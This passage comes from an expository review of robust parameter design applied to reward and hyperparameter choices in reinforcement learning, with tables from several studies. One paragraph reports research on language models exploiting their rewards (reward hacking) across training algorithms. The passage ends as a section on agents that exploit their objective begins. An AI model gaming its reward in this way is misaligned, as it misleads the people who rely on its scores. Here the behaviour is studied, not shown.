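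A reward in this world is a list of four numbers, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric corresponds to [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each number and dropped lists that obviously described the wrong task, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns to estimate future reward for every action in every state. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5 and with learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05.

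Some rewards worked well under only one setup. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.8 but only 6 at γ = 0.99. Agents trained on [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] did better at the higher discount factor, averaging about 50 steps at γ = 0.99 and 5 at γ = 0.5. The first result may occur because a penalty of 1 per step adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 and to −100 at γ = 0.99. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they have much further to move at γ = 0.99.

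Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted to a learning context if some other reward does worse in that context but better on average over a wider range of contexts. Even a tiny reversal meets this definition, so they also measured how much the whole ranking of rewards changed from one setup to another.

They used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which compares the rewards two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same reward wins in both setups and discordant if the winner changes. With P concordant pairs, Q discordant pairs and no ties,

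τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

For example, four rewards make six pairs. If five keep their order and one reverses, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Booth and colleagues used τ_b, which adjusts the denominator for ties. The last column of the table shows the share of pairs that keep their order, calculated as (1 + τ)/2, ignoring ties.

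| Setups compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
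| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

PPO and A2C are algorithms that adjust a neural network's policy directly, while DDQN is a neural-network version of Q-learning. Training these networks takes minutes per agent, so Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on only 107 rewards, which expert designers had written in a separate study. Of the correlations between algorithms, only the one between PPO and A2C differs clearly from zero.

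Suppose a designer picks two rewards at random from the list and finds that one beats the other at γ = 0.99. If the designer then lowers the discount factor to 0.8, the chance that the same reward is still better is about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A designer who tunes a reward under one setup should therefore expect to tune it again after changing the setup.

Chance explains part of the disagreement. If many rewards work about equally well, ten training runs are too few to rank them reliably, and τ would be well below 1 even between two repeats of the same setup. Extreme results also tend to be less extreme when repeated. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents first averaged about 46 steps without hunger per episode and A2C agents almost none. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, so the gap almost halved but was still large.

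Another limit is that the score counts every episode of training. Suppose one reward teaches an agent to go 90 steps without hunger after 500 of its 2,000 episodes, and another does so after 1,500. If the agents achieve nothing before then, they score 135,000 and 45,000, although their finished policies are identical. This difference may not matter to someone who ships a finished policy, but it probably matters to someone who pays for each training run or whose robot learns in a customer's home.

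*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* provides a partial check because it scores agents at the end of training. It tests 17 rewards in a 4 × 4 version of the same world, using Q-learning and two closely related algorithms, each at 18 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate (how often the agent tries a random action). With five of the rewards, agents averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with about 96 for the best policy. All five give a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, which an agent can collect indefinitely by standing at the water and drinking. Agents trained with the other 12 rewards, which don't give a positive number for that state, averaged between 30 and 52 steps.

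One feature of a reward therefore predicted failure across nearly all these setups, but the algorithms were much more alike than those in the earlier comparison, and the discount factor was always 0.99. Results for the 12 better rewards varied widely with the setup and the training run, with standard deviations from 34 to 44 steps. A designer who considered only variation would have chosen the reward with the smallest standard deviation, 0.3, which also had the lowest average of the 17, 1.1.

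### Searching for rewards and settings together

If the best reward depends on the training settings, a designer can search for both at once. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) first mapped this dependence in LunarLander, a simulation in which a probe should land as quickly as possible. They paired each of three reward weights (for distance, speed and tilt) with each of three training settings, including the discount factor and the learning rate. They then trained ten PPO agents on every combination of 100 weight values and 100 setting values, which makes 100,000 training runs per pair.

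The best weight on distance changed greatly with the settings, the best weight on speed changed less, and the best weight on tilt stayed near zero. At the edge of some regions of good performance, a slightly different weight made training fail. Dierkes and colleagues also found weights that worked badly at every value of the setting.

Dierkes and colleagues then ran an automatic search in LunarLander and three other simulations. In two of these, a walking robot should travel as far as possible; one robot is a four-legged "ant" and the other a humanoid. In the third, called Wipe, a robot arm should clean as much dirt as possible off a table. The search tries many combinations of weights and settings in short training runs and gives longer runs to the most promising ones. They searched over the reward weights alone, the training settings alone, and both together, always with the same amount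 of computing. They used PPO and another common algorithm, SAC.

The table gives the median results when they retrained agents with the combinations they had found. The figures in brackets are standard deviations as percentages of the mean.

| Task and algorithm | Weights only | Settings only | Both | Both, with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing time, PPO (lower is better) | 287 | 265 | 234 (25%) | 227 (15%) |
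| Landing time, SAC (lower is better) | 175 | 194 | 177 (23%) | 182 (21%) |
| Ant's distance, PPO | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 (12%) | 7,923 (6%) |
| Ant's distance, SAC | 7,927 | 8,282 | 8,199 (23%) | 8,169 (18%) |
| Humanoid's distance, PPO | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 (7%) | 5,485 (1%) |
| Humanoid's distance, SAC | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 (12%) | 6,103 (1%) |
| Dirt wiped, SAC | 108 | 132 | 136 (8%) | 130 (10%) |

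Leaving the penalty aside, searching over both gave the best result in four of the seven cases and came within little more than 1% of the best in the others. The extra possibilities did not noticeably slow the search. The gains were clearest for the humanoid and the robot arm.

The gains from tuning the weights and the settings separately did not add up to the gain from tuning them together. With default weights and settings, the PPO humanoid travelled 4,196. Tuning the weights alone added 268 and tuning the settings alone added 630, but tuning both added 1,237. In LunarLander with PPO, tuning only the weights made landings slower than the default time of 273, while tuning both made them much faster. The SAC humanoid gained less from joint tuning than the sum of its separate gains. These comparisons are rough because each number comes from separate searches that may have been lucky or unlucky.

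Booth and colleagues suggest that designers write down one reward that defines the task and keep it fixed, then treat the reward used in training as another training setting. The fixed reward allows a fair comparison of algorithms, and the training reward can change whenever the algorithm does.

### What the variance penalty covers

The last column of the table comes from searches that maximised

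(mean of the task metric) − (standard deviation of the task metric)

This is close to the aim of robust parameter design. It counts one more unit of standard deviation as equal to losing one unit of average performance. In the cake example with the reversed interaction, the taller recipe would score slightly higher, at 79 − 11.2 = 67.8 against 69 − 2.2 = 66.8 for the steadier one.

The penalty reduced the relative variation in six of the seven cases, with little loss of performance. For the SAC humanoid, the standard deviation fell from 12% of the mean to 1%, while the distance rose slightly. With PPO, the ant's variation halved, while its distance fell by 1.6%. With SAC, landings became 3% slower and only slightly more consistent. In the seventh case, the robot arm wiped 4% less dirt and its results became more variable.

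This variation came from random starting positions and other random events within a single environment. Dierkes and colleagues ran each policy for many episodes of the simulation it had trained in, and did not change the gravity, the robot's weight or the kind of dirt.

The total variance of the task metric M across conditions of use z splits into two parts:

Var(M) = E[Var(M | z)] + Var(E[M | z])

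The term E[Var(M | z)] is the average variation within a condition, and Var(E[M | z]) is the variation in the average across conditions. The penalty covers only the variation within the one condition used for training. Suppose one robot falls in 5% of its runs on any floor, while another never falls on a dry floor and always falls on a wet one. In tests on a dry floor, the penalty would lower only the first robot's score.

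A designer could keep the same search but run each trained policy under several conditions, then calculate the mean and standard deviation of all the results. The designer should also look at variation between training runs, because Dierkes and colleagues scored each combination by its average over three runs and did not penalise differences among them.

### Whether a small array would choose the right reward

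The method's fourth assumption is that effects are few and regular enough for small arrays. In its simplest form, this means that changing the discount factor raises or lowers every reward's score by the same amount. The ranking of rewards would then be the same at every discount factor, and τ would be 1 apart from chance variation. Booth and colleagues found values far below 1, from 0.04 to 0.12.

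A more recent experiment lets us see what an additive analysis would have chosen. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a program that searches for a hidden string of n bits by making guesses and learning how many bits are right. In each round, the agent decides how many guesses the program makes. The task metric is the total number of guesses the program needs to find the string, divided by n, so lower is better.

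They compared three rewards with DDQN. The plain reward is the number of bits gained minus the number of guesses. The scaled reward divides this by n, and the shifted reward adds a negative constant to encourage exploration. They combined each reward with five discount factors and four values of n from 50 to 300, and trained ten agents for each combination, for a total of 600 training runs. This is a crossed array with retraining, where n is the noise factor.

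The next table averages the results over the four sizes. These results come from the best policies found during training, so, unlike in Hungry Thirsty, slow learning does not count against a reward.

| Reward | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 | γ = 0.9998 | γ = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.06 | 6.88 | 6.20 | 5.61 | 5.58 | 6.27 |
| Scaled | 6.93 | 5.98 | 5.97 | 5.57 | 5.53 | 6.00 |
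| Shifted | 6.67 | 5.52 | 5.63 | 5.72 | 5.71 | 5.85 |
| Average | 6.88 | 6.13 | 5.93 | 5.63 | 5.61 | |

An engineer who chose the reward and the discount separately, each by its average score, would pick the shifted reward, the best of the three rewards, and γ = 1, the best of the five discounts. That combination scores 5.71 and ranks seventh out of 15, while the best combination, the shifted reward with γ = 0.99, scores 5.52. The engineer's choice is only about 3.5% worse here, but the engineer would make this mistake even with complete data. A smaller array could lead to a worse choice, because it mixes the interaction into its estimates of the separate effects.

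Problem size affected which reward was best much less than the discount γ did. At all four sizes, the shifted reward ranked first, the scaled reward second and the plain reward last when γ = 0.99, but the shifted reward ranked last when γ = 1. The interaction between two control factors, the reward and the discount, was therefore the main obstacle to choosing a reward.

The crossed array also shows a useful control-by-noise interaction between the discount factor γ and the problem size n. With the plain reward and γ = 0.99, the agents slightly beat a rule derived from theory at n = 50, but at n = 300 they needed 37% more guesses than the rule did. With γ = 1, they beat it at every size. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that at γ = 0.99 the agent gives too little weight to the later part of long searches. A designer who tested only small problems would have had little reason to change the discount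 factor.

After the algorithm was changed to PPO, the agents beat the theoretical rule in only a few cases on the smallest problems. A week of automatic tuning made training steadier, but on the larger problems it produced slightly worse policies than the default settings.

Taguchi's defenders recommended removing interactions by choosing the levels of one factor according to those of another. The shifted reward is a good candidate for this. In a very long run, a constant b added at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to the return, which is 100b at γ = 0.99 and 5,000b at γ = 0.9998. A designer could keep this total the same by shrinking b in proportion to 1 − γ. At γ = 1 the constant would disappear and leave the plain reward, which did well there. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the growing total harmed training, but they found that the size of the network's updates levelled off. Their explanation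 is therefore incomplete, and the remedy would need testing.

Interactions can also be small to begin with. In Alfares and Khoogar's experiment, the effects of five reward weights were almost exactly additive. But they kept the algorithm and training settings fixed, so their results can't show whether the best weights would change with the settings.

More generally, engineers have designs for estimating interactions, but these require more runs. With k factors at two levels, there are one average, k separate effects and k(k − 1)/2 pairwise interactions to estimate. The LunarLander search has four reward weights and four PPO settings, which makes 37 unknowns. A standard design that separates all of them takes 64 runs, while one that ignores interactions takes 12.

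For the robot arm, with seven weights and seven SAC settings, there are 106 unknowns, so the design needs at least 106 runs before any repeats. If the designer ignores interactions between two weights or between two settings, and estimates only those between a weight and a setting, 64 unknowns remain. The automatic search used computing time equal to 80 full training runs.

Even these designs test each factor at only two levels, which is risky because LunarLander has abrupt boundaries. A designer can use a small array to discard weights that hardly matter, such as the one on tilt. The designer can then search over the remaining weights and settings together, using earlier results to choose each run.

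### Rewards tested beyond the setup that produced them

Several recent systems have a language model write the reward as code, and their developers mostly compare results under a single setup. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o divides a robot's task into stages and writes a function that measures progress through them. The reward uses this function as a potential, so in theory it does not change which policy is best. On two difficult simulated robot tasks, agents trained with this reward succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with less than 15% for agents trained with rival methods.

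Every method in that comparison used the same learning algorithm and training settings. This is the usual way to make a comparison fair, but the settings may suit one reward better than another. The guarantee about the best policy doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover how quickly a particular algorithm will find that policy. A gap of 85 percentage points is probably too large to reverse easily, although some of the largest gaps in Hungry Thirsty did reverse.

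*MLREF* (2026) changes one part of the setup, the length of training. A language model writes the rewards, and the search scores each one after 3,000 rounds of training. The final test then trains new agents for 20,000 rounds. It uses PPO in a configuration taken from an earlier system, so good results would not show that the reward suits another algorithm.

Some experiments also use language models as the agents. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training algorithms on models of several sizes, using rewards that the models can exploit. GRPO resisted exploitation best at every size and RLOO was consistently vulnerable, but DAPO improved so sharply with size that it moved up the ranking at 8 billion parameters. A developer who picks an algorithm by testing small models may therefore pick the wrong one for a large model.

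The best setting can depend on the environment as well as the algorithm. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the number of rewards in each cluster on a grid. As the number fell from 20 to 2, higher discount factors worked better, especially when the rewards were widely scattered. A designer who knows only that this number will vary has to choose a compromise discount factor, unless the agent can adjust it.

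Some rewards still work when the environment changes. Chen and colleagues learned a reward from demonstrations in LunarLander, added wind to the simulation, and found that the reward still produced a good policy. This is encouraging but covers only one kind of change. Metoyer also describes earlier work in which an automatic search produced two curiosity algorithms (algorithms that reward an agent for exploring) that matched or beat published ones in very different domains.

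*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to using robust parameter design for a reward without retraining. It trains agents only in a simulation's default physics, tests them in worlds with different physics, and uses the scores to choose the parameters of the shaping reward. The final test uses another set of unseen worlds. The tasks are balancing a pole and making three kinds of simulated robot run.

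The method creates the worlds that guide the choice by multiplying two physical quantities by the same number, between 0.1 and 3, so both are always low or high together. If they were a robot's weight and the floor's friction, for example, the search would never test a heavy robot on a slippery floor, and it might choose a reward that fails there.

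## Experiments on training settings across environments

Designers usually inherit training settings, such as the learning rate, from earlier methods or tune them for the method at hand, as Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues observe in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024). Inheriting a setting saves work if it suits the new environment, but otherwise the agent may learn badly even with a good reward. Several large experiments have measured how much performance designers lose by using the same settings in every environment.

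### The cost of using one combination everywhere

*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) defines an algorithm's sensitivity as how much its score depends on tuning for each environment. Suppose a designer choosing among three combinations of settings trains a new agent with each one in two environments.

| Combination | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Average |
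|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

A designer who tunes for each environment uses A in the first and B in the second, for an average of (1.0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95. A designer who has to use one combination in both picks C and gets 0.75. The sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20. If Γ(e, h) is the score of combination h in environment e, the general formula is

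sensitivity = averageₑ[maxₕ Γ(e, h)] − maxₕ[averageₑ Γ(e, h)]

C is not the best choice in either environment, so a designer who tuned settings in one environment and copied the winner to the other would miss C. Copying A gives 0.2 in the second environment, and copying B gives 0.3 in the first.

Sensitivity comes from control-by-noise interactions, with the environment as the noise factor. Without such interactions, one combination would score best in every environment and sensitivity would be zero. Performance can still vary across environments when sensitivity is zero. If A had the best score in both environments, sensitivity would be zero even though A scores 1.0 in one and 0.2 in the other. An algorithm that fails in every environment with every combination also has zero sensitivity. Adkins and colleagues therefore plot sensitivity against the tuned score rather than reporting it alone.

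They also have to put different environments on one scale, because a good agent's return on one robot can be orders of magnitude larger than on another. They rescale the results for each environment so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. Each result is the average return over all of training, so slow learning lowers the score, as it did in Hungry Thirsty.

The experiment tested PPO and six variants of it on five simulated robots. It varied four settings: the learning rates of PPO's two networks, the strength of a bonus for varied behaviour, and a number that controls how far the agent's estimates rely on rewards it has received. Five values of each setting make 625 combinations. Running each combination 200 times on every robot with every algorithm took over 4.3 million runs. The experiment did not vary the reward or the discount factor.

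Each variant normalises, or rescales, a quantity used in training. This mostly made tuning harder, although designers hope it will make tuning easier by removing the large differences in reward size between environments. Three variants rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. All three raised both tuned performance and sensitivity.

The value of such a method depends on how the designer will tune. The tuned score minus the sensitivity is the score of the best single combination of settings. The most familiar of the three methods standardises the advantages within each small batch of data. It raised the tuned score by more than the sensitivity, so it helps even a designer who uses one combination everywhere. The other two divide the advantage by the range of recent returns. They raised the sensitivity by more than the tuned score,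 so a designer who can't retune would do better without them.

Of the remaining variants, compressing the estimates of future reward with a logarithm lowered performance. Rescaling the agent's observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

These comparisons held up fairly well when Adkins and colleagues left out each robot in turn. However, they discarded combinations that made training break down in more than 10% of runs, and for the remaining combinations they averaged only the runs that did not break down. A combination that breaks down in 9% of runs therefore looks better than it would if the failed runs were counted.

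They also counted how many settings a designer must retune for each robot to reach 95% of the fully tuned score, with the other settings kept at their values in the best single combination. For some variants, performance levelled off after three settings were tuned. For others, it rose almost linearly with the number of settings tuned, so a designer could not safely leave any setting untuned.

### Choosing a single combination

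Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the search for a single combination into a standard procedure:

1. Train a few agents, such as three, with every combination in every environment.
2. Convert each result into the share of all results in that environment that it beats.
3. Pick the combination with the highest average across environments.
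4. Train many new agents with that combination in each environment, and report their results.

The first three steps amount to a crossed array with retraining, and the fourth is a confirmation test. The procedure uses the mean across environments and ignores the variance.

Patterson and colleagues tested how reliably algorithms can be ranked when each uses one combination of settings across all environments. They ran four algorithms in six small environments, with tasks such as balancing a pole, driving a weak car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. They ran every combination 250 times in each environment, then simulated 10,000 smaller studies by sampling from the results. With three runs per combination in the first step, the procedure ranked the four algorithms correctly in every simulated study. Tuning for each environment separately, also with three runs, gave a wrong ranking between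 7% and 54% of the time, depending on the environment. Chance errors partly cancel when the designer averages over environments, so finding one good compromise takes fewer runs than finding the best combination for each environment.

Using a single combination of settings across environments lowered performance by almost 0.4 in some cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with tuning for each environment separately. One neural-network algorithm looked reliable when tuned separately, but with a single combination it did worse than random behaviour in two of the six environments. For another algorithm, DQN, very few learning rates worked well in both pole balancing and a maze with puddles.

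A designer who wants to avoid such failures could choose the combination with the best result in its worst environment. Patterson and colleagues tried this and got similar results with slightly less variation. But pole balancing was the worst environment for many of DQN's combinations, so that task probably determined the choice and performance in spacecraft landing hardly mattered.

They also tested a common shortcut, tuning in a few environments and using the result in all of them. Tuning in two of the six, chosen at random, gave unreliable rankings even with 100 runs per combination. With three runs, the ranking was right only about 40% of the time. Tuning in four environments worked better, but the number of runs needed cancelled out the saving from using fewer environments. Repeating tests in the chosen environments did not make up for leaving out the others, which is similar to what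 Villin and colleagues found for demonstrations.

Variation between training runs complicates the choice further. With one common set of training settings, about 70% of DQN agents scored around 20 at pole balancing and the rest scored around 250. The average is close to 90, but almost no agent scored near that. Patterson and colleagues found that the best learning rate depended on what the designer wanted. A rate of 2⁻⁹ gave the highest average, 2⁻¹⁰ gave the best successful runs, and the much higher 2⁻⁷ was best for avoiding complete failures. A designer who ships one policy can train several and discard the failures, so 2⁻¹⁰ might suit. A designer whose product trains in the customer's home can't discard failed runs and might prefer 2⁻⁷.

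### When the environment varies during training

Most products face smaller changes in use than going from a pole to a spacecraft. Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer (2022) studied smaller changes within a task in *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational*. They trained agents to swing up a pendulum under varying gravity and to swing up a two-link arm whose first link varied in length. Only some agents received the gravity or length as an input. An automatic tuner adjusted the discount factor, learning rate and other settings during training, and the researchers then trained new agents with the resulting schedules.

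Agents that could see the condition did better, with best scores of about −262 against −312 on the pendulum and −80 against −185 on the arm (closer to zero is better). However, their settings were harder to tune. On the arm, most of their training runs failed even with tuned schedules, which did not happen when the length was hidden. In LunarLander with varying gravity, the tuner found no schedule that worked for agents that could see the gravity, while agents that couldn't see it improved but never solved the task.

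Eimer and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the LunarLander failure, including that the network was too small to use the extra input and that no combination of training settings suits every level of gravity. They call their conclusions preliminary because they tuned each case with only one random seed. If the pattern holds, a designer who gives a robot a friction sensor should expect to retune its training settings, even if the floors and the reward stay the same.

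### Default settings from 162,864 policies

Omi, Bae and colleagues (September 2026) ran the largest study of the subject, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million hours of computing on graphics cards. The tasks included simulated robots, mazes and Atari games. The agents learned offline, from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour, without practising. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 1 matches whatever produced the record, such as a person or a trained agent.

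For most algorithms, they tried about 200 combinations on each dataset. They then worked out default settings for six of the algorithms in three steps:

1. For each environment, keep the best tenth of the trials, which is about 20 out of 200.
2. Pool these trials across environments.
3. Take the median of each numerical setting, and the most common value of each setting that is a choice between categories.

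The median keeps one unusual environment from having much effect. If good learning rates in three environments were 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.01, the median would be 0.0003, while the mean would be about 0.0035, which is far too high for two of them.

The researchers tested the new defaults on 25 environments in five groups of five. They calculated the defaults for each group from the other four, so the test shows how well the values work in new environments. They compared the results with those from the existing defaults in d3rlpy, a library for offline reinforcement learning.

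| Settings | Interquartile mean score | Average shortfall below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Median defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Tuned for each environment | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. By both measures, the median defaults achieved half the gain that full tuning would have, without any trials in the new environment. But the interquartile mean leaves out the worst failures, which matter most to a designer who wants robustness. The average shortfall, which includes them, is still large at 0.41.

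The remaining gap of 0.23 between the interquartile means resembles the sensitivity that Adkins and colleagues measure, but it comes from a harder test. Their formula uses results from every environment to pick the best single combination, whereas the median defaults were tested in environments not used to choose them.

### Why the defaults transfer, and why they fall short

Omi and colleagues suspected that the best value of a setting differs between environments but that good values cover wide, overlapping ranges. They took the best quarter of trials in each environment and found the smallest region that held 80% of those trials' values. Depending on the algorithm, the median default fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, compared with 33% to 63% for the library default and 52% to 63% for a value picked at random from the search range. So the good regions are wide, and a value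 near the middle of many of them is more likely to fall inside the good region of a new environment.

The advantage over a random value looks modest for one setting but grows across several. If an algorithm has seven independent settings and each default fits 75% of the time, all seven fit together about 13% of the time, compared with about 2% if each fits 58% of the time. Even at the 75% rate, the defaults would usually miss the good region for at least one setting, which helps explain why full tuning still scored much higher.

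The most influential setting also changed between environments. Omi and colleagues measured a setting's influence by how closely the ranking of trials by its value matched their ranking by score. On the Atari games, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On the other tasks, the discount factor mattered most for BCQ and the network size for Decision Transformer. For ACT, which plans several actions at a time, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of planned actions it carries out before replanning mattered most in one kitchen task and on two humanoid datasets.

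Environments can differ in which setting has the most influence and still share good values. Influence depends on how fast the score falls outside the good values, not on where those values are. For example, one environment might work with any discount factor but need a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.001, while another might work with any learning rate but need a discount factor above 0.98. Only the learning rate has influence in the first environment and only the discount factor in the second, but a learning rate of 0.0003 with a discount factor of 0.99 works in both.

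A designer therefore can't safely use one environment to decide which settings to leave out of an array for another. The rank correlation used to measure influence can also miss a setting that matters a great deal. If scores rise towards the middle of the setting's range and fall beyond it, the correlation can be close to zero.

### Median defaults and crossed arrays

The JumpStart search tried different combinations of settings on each dataset and used early results to choose later trials. It found strong combinations for each dataset, but it did not record how the same combination performed on all of them. A crossed array would provide those results, so the designer could choose a combination whose performance on every dataset is known.

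The median procedure treats each setting separately, as Taguchi's "pick the winner" analysis does, so it can produce a combination that nobody has run. If two settings work only when one is high and the other low, the good trials will include both arrangements, and the medians may fall in the middle, where the combination fails. The procedure also ignores how much performance is lost, so an environment where the default fails completely has no more effect on the median than one where it loses a few points.

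A crossed array, which tests the same combinations on every dataset, would not have needed more training runs. For several algorithms, the JumpStart search ran 11,400 trials on the 57 datasets outside Atari, enough to test 200 combinations on each dataset. A crossed array would have shown which combinations were steady across datasets, but it would probably have found weaker combinations for individual datasets because it could not have concentrated on promising areas. The study has a better confirmation test than Byrne and Taguchi's connector experiment, which confirmed the chosen design under only one set of conditions.

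The algorithm is also a control factor, and the best algorithm for one source of data was often not the best for another. Omi and colleagues grouped the non-Atari datasets by the source of the recorded behaviour, such as people, scripted controllers or trained agents, and ranked the algorithms within each group. The average rank correlation between groups was about 0.17, compared with 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. A designer who picks an algorithm using data from a scripted controller therefore has little reason to expect it to be best on data from people.

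They had more success when they used what a designer can know in advance, such as the source of the data and the length of an episode, to predict which three algorithms to try. The best of those three fell short of the best algorithm by 0.030 on average, compared with 0.091 for the best of the three algorithms that did best overall.

All these studies measure transfer with retraining, or M(π(x, z), z) in the earlier notation. Adkins and colleagues trained a new agent for every robot, and an agent trained on one robot could not control some of the others because their joints differ. Eimer and colleagues' agents experienced many levels of gravity, but during training rather than after it. The results can help a designer prepare the next training run, but they are little help in predicting how a finished agent will cope with a change.

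### Settings for training language models

Developers who pretrain language models can often tune training settings on a small model and use the results on a large one. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) describes rules for adjusting the settings as models become wider and deeper, but finds that the best settings do not carry over to longer training without further adjustment. Reinforcement learning usually starts from an existing model, so the developer can't simply make it narrower to run a trial with less compute.

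A language model is a stack of similar layers, or blocks. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) propose finding the best learning rate while training only the last block, then scaling it for all k blocks. They divide the rate by k if the computer keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, and by √k if it updates 16-bit weights directly. The second divisor is smaller because rounding cancels many small updates, and a higher rate makes up for this. Few designers would think to list numerical precision as a control factor, but for a model with 32 blocks the divisors are 32 and about 5.7, so using the wrong rule would put the learning rate off by a factor of 5.7.

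Most of Chen and colleagues' experiments did not involve reinforcement learning. In the one that did, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on school mathematics problems. The best learning rate fell by a factor of k^0.80 with the 32-bit copy and k^0.57 without it, where the predicted factors were k and k^0.5. With 32 blocks and the 32-bit copy, this means dividing the rate by 16 rather than the predicted 32. The error may not matter much, because several neighbouring rates worked almost equally well. However, the experiment tested transfer from part of a model to the whole of the same model, and Chen and colleagues did not test settings other than the learning rate.

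Other researchers still tune case by case. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a new learning-rate search for each starting model and each of two optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into updates. This does not show that reusing a learning rate from one case in another would have failed.

The best evidence about tasks comes from *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used about 120,000 hours of computing on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each mathematics problem, a model writes n answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. The researchers classed problems as easy if one of the models could already solve them 30% to 60% of the time, and as hard if it could solve them at most about 6% of the time.

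The experiments showed a clear control-by-noise interaction between the training objective and problem difficulty. Developers often add two terms to the objective, one that encourages varied answers and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. Training with both terms gave the best results on the easy problems. On the hard problems, they made training unstable, and removing them gave higher rewards. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems was also most stable without them. Since difficulty here is relative to the model, a developer who moves to a stronger model might need different settings for the same problems.

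The best number of answers per problem followed a more regular pattern, rising with the amount of computing available and then levelling off. Larger values also helped the other two models when there was enough computing. The point where the best number levelled off varied. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to 512 answers, but with 500 problems it stopped improving at 256. On the hard problems, 512 gave worse final results than smaller numbers. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) likewise finds that the best number, among values from 4 to 32, depends on the computing budget. A developer can reuse the rule of generating more answers when more computing is available, but has to find the right number again for each model and dataset.

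The best n also depended on the task metric. It was larger for getting all four answers right than for getting at least one right on easy problems, but smaller on hard ones.

Cheng and colleagues also found a way to adjust one setting to suit another, as Taguchi's defenders recommended. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the number of answers in a batch, so a rate of 0.000001 for 1,024 answers becomes about 0.0000028 for 8,192. Keeping the rate constant slowed learning, and raising it in direct proportion to the number of answers made training unstable.

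Some training recipes seem to need less tuning than these results might suggest. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that many choices, such as the order of the problems and the way training averages errors, mainly change how much computing a model needs to reach its peak performance, and hardly change the peak itself. Stable recipes also improve predictably enough for developers to forecast a large run from smaller ones, as the researchers did for a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

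*JustRL* (2025) reports that training two small models with fixed settings matched or beat more complicated recipes, using half the computing. *LLMZero* (2026) argues that fixed schedules are not the best option and uses language models to change the settings during training. On all four of its tasks, the schedules it found increased the length and number of answers over time, while the learning rate, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the randomness of the answers mostly rose and fell. Both results can be true, because fixed settings may match existing recipes and still leave room for improvement.

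Nearly all of this evidence again concerns retraining, but Cheng and colleagues also tested finished models on problems unlike those they had trained on. They compared three training mixtures, each with 8 and with 64 answers per problem, and tested the models on hard, easy and very easy problems. Models trained only on hard problems became much worse at the easier ones. Making half the training problems easy mostly prevented this, but made the models slightly worse at hard problems. Adding very easy problems did not help and sometimes made results worse. The mixture of training problems is a control factor and the difficulty of the problems in use is a noise factor, so this is a small crossed array in which finished models were tested without retraining.

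## Experiments on agents that exploit or misread their objective

Training shapes an agent's behaviour around its score, whereas a rubber connector behaves the same however engineers score it. Three of the method's assumptions may therefore fail for agents: that the measurement does not depend on the settings under test, that the noise does not depend on them, and that the product behaves in use as it did in the test.

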